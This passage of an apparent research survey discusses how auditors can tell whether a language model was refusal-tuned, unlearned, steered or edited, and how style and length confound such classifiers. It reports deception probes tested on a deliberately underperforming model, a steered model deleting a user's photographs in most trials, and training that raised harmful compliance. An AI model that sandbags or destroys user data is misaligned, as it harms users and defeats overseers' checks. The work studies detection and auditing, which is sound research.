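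One experiment used a fixed sentence to examine deception probes, which again are not intervention classifiers. The researcher trained the probes on 287 role-played dialogues and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, some from a model that was deliberately underperforming. The fixed sentence replaced everything in a response except the chosen answer. The researcher trained one probe on activations averaged over the whole response and another on activations averaged over the last four tokens.

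| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

With the original activations averaged over whole responses, the probe mostly scored honest responses above deceptive ones, which is backwards. Substituting the fixed sentence raised the result to 0.428 but made the other probe worse, so the rise may not mean that the format of the responses had misled the probe and that the fixed sentence corrected this. The effect of the rewrite depended on a detail of the measurement that many reports would leave out.

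The replacement also removed the model's reasoning, which had been the basis for labelling a response deceptive, so neither change in AUROC measures style alone. The markup tags are an unlikely explanation, because deleting only the tags had not meaningfully improved the ranking in earlier tests. The questions could be another confound, since a question's source dataset alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, and rewriting the responses does not remove that clue.

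### Over-adjustment and assigned lengths

Matching, stratification and regression all use the lengths the outputs happen to have. When the intervention affects length, these methods can remove part of its effect, as may have happened when Jisun adjusted the empathy scores. Han's tests on investment advice show how badly this kind of adjustment can fail, and provide an alternative.

The original Qwen model included the risk warnings recommended by a Korean industry standard in 27.6% of the cases that called for them. The version fine-tuned on short rewritten answers did so in 6.1%. Those figures come from a strict phrase search, and a looser one gave 36.4% and 14.0%, a similar drop of about 22 percentage points. The fine-tuned version's answers to general questions were also about a tenth as long as the original's.

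Han first tried to adjust for length by regression. The estimated effect of the fine-tuning changed sign, implying that the fine-tuned model would give more warnings than the original at equal length. Han rejected this result as over-adjustment.

Suppose the fine-tuning changes length by $\lambda$, each unit of length changes the rate of warnings by $\beta$, and the fine-tuning also has a direct effect $\tau$. The total effect is

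$$\tau + \beta\lambda.$$

Regression on length leaves only $\tau$, so it excludes the drop in warnings that came from shorter answers, even though the fine-tuning caused that drop. It can also get $\tau$ wrong. Questions about risky products may call for both longer answers and more warnings, which would inflate the estimate of $\beta$. In an invented example, the true direct effect is −4 points and the effect through length is −18, for a total of −22. If the regression overestimates $\beta$ by half, the estimated effect through length is −27 points and the estimated direct effect is +5.

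Selecting outputs by behaviour causes a similar problem. When Han gave the fine-tuned model further safety training, the stereotyped share of its answers to ambiguous questions rose from 86% to 93% because the model was answering different questions, not because it had become more prejudiced. It now declined 827 questions to which it had previously given a stereotyped answer, and gave a stereotyped answer to only 11 that it had previously declined. An auditor who compares only refusals, or only full answers, may likewise be comparing responses to different questions.

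To study length without this problem, Han used a system prompt to ask each version for answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, then compared the versions by requested rather than actual length. The token limit was high enough that it never cut off an answer, because a cut could have removed a warning at the end. The table shows the fine-tuned version's warning rate minus the original's, in percentage points. The first row comes from a smaller set of prompts.

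| Requested length | Looser search | Strict search |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22.3 | −21.8 |
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

The difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter lengths, but a gap of 3 to 5 points remained at the two longer ones. A difference in length is therefore enough to reproduce most of the original gap, and the regression's reversed sign was misleading.

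This does not establish that the fine-tuning reduced warnings by shortening the answers. In short answers, the original model might leave out warnings because it was told to be brief, while the fine-tuned one might leave them out because its training answers rarely contained any. Very short answers may also have too little room for warnings from either model, which would hide a difference in how readily the models give them. Han also could not confirm which model had answered in these tests.

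Assigning lengths can also rule out answer length as the explanation for a difference between models. Han trained another version to include the warnings without being told to. At every requested length, it gave them 60 to 82 percentage points more often than the original. When asked for 800 characters, its median answer had 620 characters and the original's had 1,062, so longer answers cannot explain why it gave more warnings.

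Those two medians also show that requesting the same length did not produce the same length. This is acceptable for Han's purpose because regrouping the answers by actual length would bring back the original problem. But an intervention classifier trained on these answers could still use length to tell the two versions apart. An auditor who assigns lengths should therefore report how accurately length alone identifies the condition within each request.

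## Tests that tie a prediction to an internal change

Matching, rewriting and assigned lengths control only the features of style that the experimenter has thought of, and a classifier may use others. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), a language model scored steered and unsteered texts on several features of discourse. Across models and datasets, the steered texts were more ambiguous, contradicted themselves more and used more metaphor. An auditor could equalise length, layout and refusal templates without affecting these differences, and a style-only baseline built from those three features would not detect them.

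To address the style confound, the experimenter can either build the models so that a whole style varies independently of the intervention, or start from a known internal change and check whether the predictions follow it.

### The swapped-template test

The auditor would need four models instead of two: a refusal-tuned version and an unlearned version, each in an apologetic style and a plain style. The auditor would then train a classifier on one pairing of style and intervention and test it on the other.

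| Intervention | Apologetic style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-tuned | Training | Test |
| Unlearned | Test | Training |

Suppose a stock apology appears in 90% of outputs from the apologetic models and 20% of outputs from the plain ones. A classifier that only looks for the apology is right 85% of the time on new outputs from the training pair, as in the earlier example. On the test pair, it recognises only the 20% of refusal-tuned outputs that apologise and the 10% of unlearned outputs that don't, so its accuracy is

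$$\tfrac12(0.20) + \tfrac12(0.10) = 0.15.$$

If a classifier relies on a trace of the intervention that is the same in both styles, it should do about as well on the test pair as on the training pair.

Most classifiers will probably use both style and content. In the word-count example, the classifier that combined length and content was 71% accurate. If the two versions exchanged lengths, its accuracy would fall to 37%, even though the content would be just as informative. A score below 50% therefore shows that style outweighs the other evidence, which may still be present. To look for that evidence, the auditor can train a new classifier on all four models, so that style no longer predicts the intervention. In this example, the new classifier would be 60% accurate.

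It is hard to change a model's style without changing the intervention. For the refusal-tuned versions, the auditor can vary the openings of the training refusals, as Kim and Kim did. For the unlearned versions, the auditor would need to do extra fine-tuning on harmless answers in each style, then check that this had not brought back the deleted facts. The refusal-tuned versions should get the same extra training, because otherwise its traces would reveal which intervention a model had received.

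The models should also show the behaviour equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They matched how often the models showed each quirk by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data, which brought nearly all versions within six percentage points of a reference version.

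Swapping styles does not remove side effects that an intervention has in every style. If steering makes text more metaphorical whether or not the text contains an apology, a classifier that counts metaphors will pass the style-swap test.

Devbunova's crossed experiment, which classified prompts rather than outputs, also shows how a classifier can do well without learning the intended concept. The probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format seemed to separate tests from ordinary use, but it labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. Breaking the link between tests and one format therefore had not produced a general detector of tests.

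### New prompts, templates and models

The test data should therefore include new prompts and a new template as well as the swapped pairing. New prompts, for instance about other people, show whether the classifier has memorised answers to particular questions. A new template, such as refusals that begin by thanking the user, shows whether it has only learned how each intervention looks in the two familiar styles.

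Testing the classifier on new models matters most. Ten thousand answers from one unlearned model are still a sample of one model, and the classifier may have learned the habits of that training run. High accuracy on answers from only two models is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will work on another. The auditor should train several models for each combination of style and intervention, hold some out of the classifier's training data, and report accuracy for each model separately.

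The strictest version holds out a whole model family, for example by training on Llama and Qwen and testing on Gemma. A failure is hard to interpret because the same intervention may work differently in another family. Even a success would not be conclusive, since Chen and colleagues' activation classifiers transferred between some families in a way that suggests they relied on a coarse cue. But if a text classifier kept its accuracy across new prompts, templates and families after a style swap, most of the proposed style-based explanations would no longer account for its results. Nobody appears to have run this full test on an intervention classifier.

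### Asking models about known edits

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the computation of eight open models and asked each one whether anything had changed. The models came from seven families and had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each model acted as the classifier, and its answer was the classification.

Each trial began with an ordinary benchmark question. A program ran the model normally, ran it again with one internal object altered, and then presented a question about the change. Most trials altered the residual stream (the activations that each layer reads and adds to) at layer 16. Others altered an attention head or a single feature that a separate tool had extracted from the activations.

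Ferrara compared the answers with three controls. In a sham run, the program changes nothing, so a model that always reports a change scores no better than chance. A random edit is meant to disturb the model as much as the real one, which tests whether the model detects the particular change or only a general disruption. Because a random vector usually disrupts the model less than a meaningful one of equal length, the program adjusts the random edit until it shifts the next-token probabilities by the same amount as the real edit. The last control is an observer, an unaltered copy of the model that receives only the visible text. If the observer does as well as the altered model, the altered model's answer could have come from the text alone.

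Two models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters each, had the most extensive tests.

| Source of the verdict | Measure | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | AUROC | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Probe at the altered layer | Accuracy | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Probe at layers 20 and 24 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |

Over all 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from these two models, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007. Ferrara calculated that any advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.0015. Qwen almost never reported a change and Mistral nearly always did, whether or not there had been one. Even the sign of the advantage is unreliable, because it reversed when Ferrara counted unreadable answers as no evidence of a change instead of discarding them.

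The activation probes show that the information was present in the models' activations. Each probe was tested on only 48 cases, so the perfect scores in later layers don't establish perfect accuracy. But for each model, none of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well as the real probe at the altered layer. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such edits also answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, which used edits that were not in its training data. The procedure can evidently detect accurate reports when a model produces them.

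Some of the controls were weaker than the design required. The random edit matched the real edit's effect only in Qwen, where it shifted the next-token probabilities by 0.231 and the real edit shifted them by 0.234. In Mistral, the random edit was about 40% more disruptive than the real one, and in the other six models Ferrara matched only the edit's size. The observer was a copy of the same model with no training for the task, which is the weakest of the three observers in the design. The other two are a stronger model and a classifier trained on outputs. In the main trials, Ferrara asked about the change before the model had written an answer, so the observer had only the prompt to read.

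These weaknesses matter little for the negative result, since the reports failed even against the sham runs. They matter more for what an intervention classifier could do. The models' own verdicts were useless, but Qwen's answers still contained some evidence of whether an edit had been made. The confidence ratings in Qwen's answers averaged 0.62 after an edit and 0.86 after a sham run, and these ratings alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the highest of eight results, but it stayed about the same when Ferrara treated unreadable answers differently.

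A positive report needs another control, because an edit can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Sham runs contain no edit, so they cannot reveal this effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) therefore asks the steered model factual questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, steering raised the preference for "yes" on these questions enough to explain the whole rise in that preference on the question about an injected thought.

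### Different internal states behind identical text

Ferrara's follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), includes a proper text-only comparison. It steered Llama and Qwen models with directions for pain, sadness and fear while they answered neutral questions, then asked them what had changed. It also used random edits that matched the pain direction's disruption to within about 3%. Each model reported once with the steering re-applied to the earlier conversation and once with only the altered text to go on.

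Re-applying the steering added almost nothing to what the models could report from the text alone. Across 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models named the right emotion with the steering re-applied but not from the text alone in only two trials, each under a different combination. Yet an activation probe could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and the difference affected behaviour. When the larger Qwen had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction and 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.

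Ferrara then trained models to report the direction, using conversations in which the written answer was always the model's own unsteered one. On 40 new tasks, the trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models named the right condition every time. Style cannot explain this result, because the text was identical in every condition and only the activations differed.

An auditor with access to activations could copy this design by feeding the same fixed answer through the refusal-tuned and unlearned versions and training a probe on their activations. The probe could not use length, apologies or fluency. It could still succeed because the two models have different weights, so the auditor would also need a version with harmless fine-tuning for comparison. The trained reporters had a similar limitation, doing well on new tasks but poorly on new states such as joy or calm, which they often labelled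 as nothing or as a related state from their training.

### Models trained to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested more thoroughly how far such training generalises. They fine-tuned seven models to say whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before the training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. No trained model reported an injection when there was none, but two of the seven detected at most half of the injections.

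The training vectors all came from one method, which subtracts average activations on neutral words from activations on the concept. All the vectors had the same length, and Gemma 2's ability to detect those made by other methods depended on their direction. In the table, a cosine similarity of 1 means a vector points in the same direction as the one from the training method, and 0 means the two are at right angles.

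| How the vector was built | Cosine similarity | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric medians instead of averages | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Main direction of variation | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random | 0.00 | 0% |

The trained model detects steering only along directions like those in its training. This is an internal counterpart of relying on a refusal template, and a test using only new concepts would have missed it. The training also lowered Gemma's score on an exam covering many subjects from 73.9% to 51.1%, and it raised the share of harmful requests that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen complied with, without any steering, from 1% to 23%.

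Besides measuring accuracy, Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced the reports back to the injected vector. As the vector's effect passes through Gemma's layers, it turns towards a direction that all the concepts share. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the effect at the last layer from the original vector. When they added only this predicted effect at the last layer, the probability that Gemma would report an injection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 for ordinary steering. Adding the original vector there gave 0.326, and adding random noise gave 0.309. Reports were more likely when they recreated this specific internal change than when they made a similar one, which is good evidence that the change causes the reports.

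### Editing a state with known consequences

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, an experimenter can change the information and see whether the later computation changes as predicted.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task for *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* in which the correct consequence of an edit is known beforehand. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the activations at the point where the model had written the current state to encode the opposite bit, but left the text unchanged. If the model computes from its activations, its next state should be the result of applying the next move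 to the edited state.

In two versions of the task, this happened 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. To test whether the edit was only pushing the model towards one particular answer, Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move. The model's answer changed accordingly. They also transplanted activations from a run in which a different continuation had followed the same state. In the harder version of the task, the model applied the current move in 80% of cases and copied the transplanted continuation in 20%.

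Ordinary steering can look just as successful when judged only by the model's output. In the same version, a steering vector built from averaged activations led to the target state 64% of the time. But it changed the activations in a quite different direction from the edit, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25, and most of the change lay outside the part of the activations that held the state.

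Shih and colleagues found a similar mismatch in two everyday tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the change in activations when the model does the task without steering. When shortened to that natural length, they had almost no effect. Transplanting the natural activations at the steered layer did not work either, so the steering had not simply recreated the state the model normally uses. They tested one layer and one task per model, which they chose because steering worked well there.

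An activation probe might detect steering of this strength just by measuring the size of the activations. It would then identify the intervention correctly from a real internal change, but it would not show how the model does the task.

### Removing a direction that detects a behaviour

Another way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it. If a direction in the activations carries refusals, deleting the component along it should make the model refuse less. In experiments on refusal and sycophancy in several open models, some directions detected a behaviour well and could also steer it, but removing them did not reduce the behaviour. For refusals in Gemma 2, removing the difference between the average activations of the two classes raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points.

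Averages can cause this failure because they absorb anything that differs between the classes. Suppose the model uses direction $u$ to refuse, and a perpendicular direction $w$ represents sentence length. If refusals also have shorter sentences, the difference between the class averages is

$$d = a\,u + b\,w,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two differences. A probe along $d$ can detect refusals through either part. Removing $d$ from the activations, however, removes only a fraction $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ of a signal along $u$. With $b = 3a$, that is one tenth, so the model keeps 90% of the signal it uses to refuse.

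One remedy is to remove the direction in which activations vary most within each class, then take the difference between the class averages. For Gemma's refusals, deleting the direction this produced lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The experiments did not establish what the variation removed in the first step represented, though sentence length and formality are plausible. In other cases, the remedy was unnecessary or slightly harmful. Even if deleting a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still have used it, since later layers may restore the missing signal.

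The auditor could apply the same test to a probe that distinguishes the unlearned version from the original. If the probe's direction represents the change made by unlearning, deleting it should affect whether the model can answer questions about the person. If deleting it changes only the length or tone of the answers, the probe is probably detecting style.

### Whether training methods lead to different refusals

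These tests are useful only if different ways of making a model refuse can produce different computations. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found such differences in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 to refuse harmful requests by three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers that begin by reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

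In all three models, each method produced its own refusal direction. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much each component contributes to refusal by swapping its activations between harmful and harmless prompts. One attention head in Llama worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33 after ordinary fine-tuning, −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After training with reasoning, the most influential component was a different kind of unit near the end of the network, with an effect of +0.90.

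The methods also produced different behaviour, so some of the differences in computation may reflect how often the models refuse. In one test, harmful requests succeeded 34% of the time with Llama after ordinary fine-tuning, 7% after training with reasoning and 1% after ORPO. ORPO also needed a different set of training examples, and the researchers did not control the length and style of the reasoning. Borderline cases were unstable, with 18 of 256 harmless prompts switching from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same model. All the models had 8 or 9 billion parameters.

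The matched quirks of Szablewski and colleagues are better evidence that training methods can differ internally while behaviour stays the same. They used four interpretability techniques to try to identify each quirk from activations on unrelated prompts. Success varied widely between versions that showed the quirk about equally often. The quirk was generally much harder to identify in copies that had learned it from another model's answers than in versions trained directly. For most of the models, a language model given only ordinary outputs could almost never identify the quirk.

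Internal traces can be artifacts too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a single subject, such as false facts about baking. The differences in their activations were enough to identify the subject, even on the first five tokens of random web text. An automated investigator given this information identified the aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. But the trace came mainly from the training data's narrow focus on one subject, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of it. A probe trained on such models might miss the same quirk in a model with more varied training, just as a text classifier might miss a refusal that opens with different words.

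### When two mechanisms give the same outputs

Suppose a model is as likely to give any particular answer to a prompt under condition $A$ as under condition $B$. Then $p_A(x) = p_B(x)$ for every output $x$, so the log likelihood ratio is always $\log 1 = 0$. Even the most accurate classifier, which would use this ratio, would have an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. Neither more answers nor a more capable classifier would help, because the answers contain no evidence about which condition produced them.

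Developers can aim for this situation deliberately. *Prompt Baking* (2024) describes a way to put the effect of a prompt into a model's weights. If $\theta$ are the original weights and $u$ is the prompt, training looks for new weights $\theta_u$ that minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid u)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta_u}(\cdot)\big).$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the new model without the prompt gives the same probabilities as the original model with it. If the developer baked the instruction to decline questions about the private individual into the weights, the baked model would answer much like the prompted one. But deleting the system prompt would return the prompted model to its original behavior and have no effect on the baked model.

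In practice the match is only approximate, because the training uses a limited sample of outputs. With enough answers, a classifier might still tell the two versions apart by detecting flaws in the imitation. Those flaws could differ in the next training run, so they would not be a general sign that an instruction is in the weights instead of the prompt.

Something similar holds for two steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that a small steering vector $v$ changes the scores of the possible next tokens by $\alpha J v$. Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activations. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

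$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. Whenever such a $v_0$ exists, there are infinitely many vectors that no observer of the output could distinguish from $v$.

The proof applies to small changes. The matrix $J$ also depends on the prompt, so a vector with no effect on one answer may affect another. To test the idea in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness. The trait scores hardly changed, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in the two models. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the added vectors had a length of one, which may have been small compared with the steering vectors, and because texts with similar trait scores can still differ.

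An auditor can observe only that two models agree on the prompts tried so far, and new prompts may reveal a difference. If none do, the auditor needs more than the models' current answers, such as access to their activations or weights, or the chance to change the models further.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ in the last part of their pretraining. After the same supervised fine-tuning, they scored within a few percentage points of one another on refusals, general ability and following instructions. When all six then received the same preference training, their refusal rates clearly diverged. The further training revealed a difference that the summary scores had not shown, although a good text classifier might have told the versions apart earlier. An auditor who could only ask the models questions could not have run the preference training.
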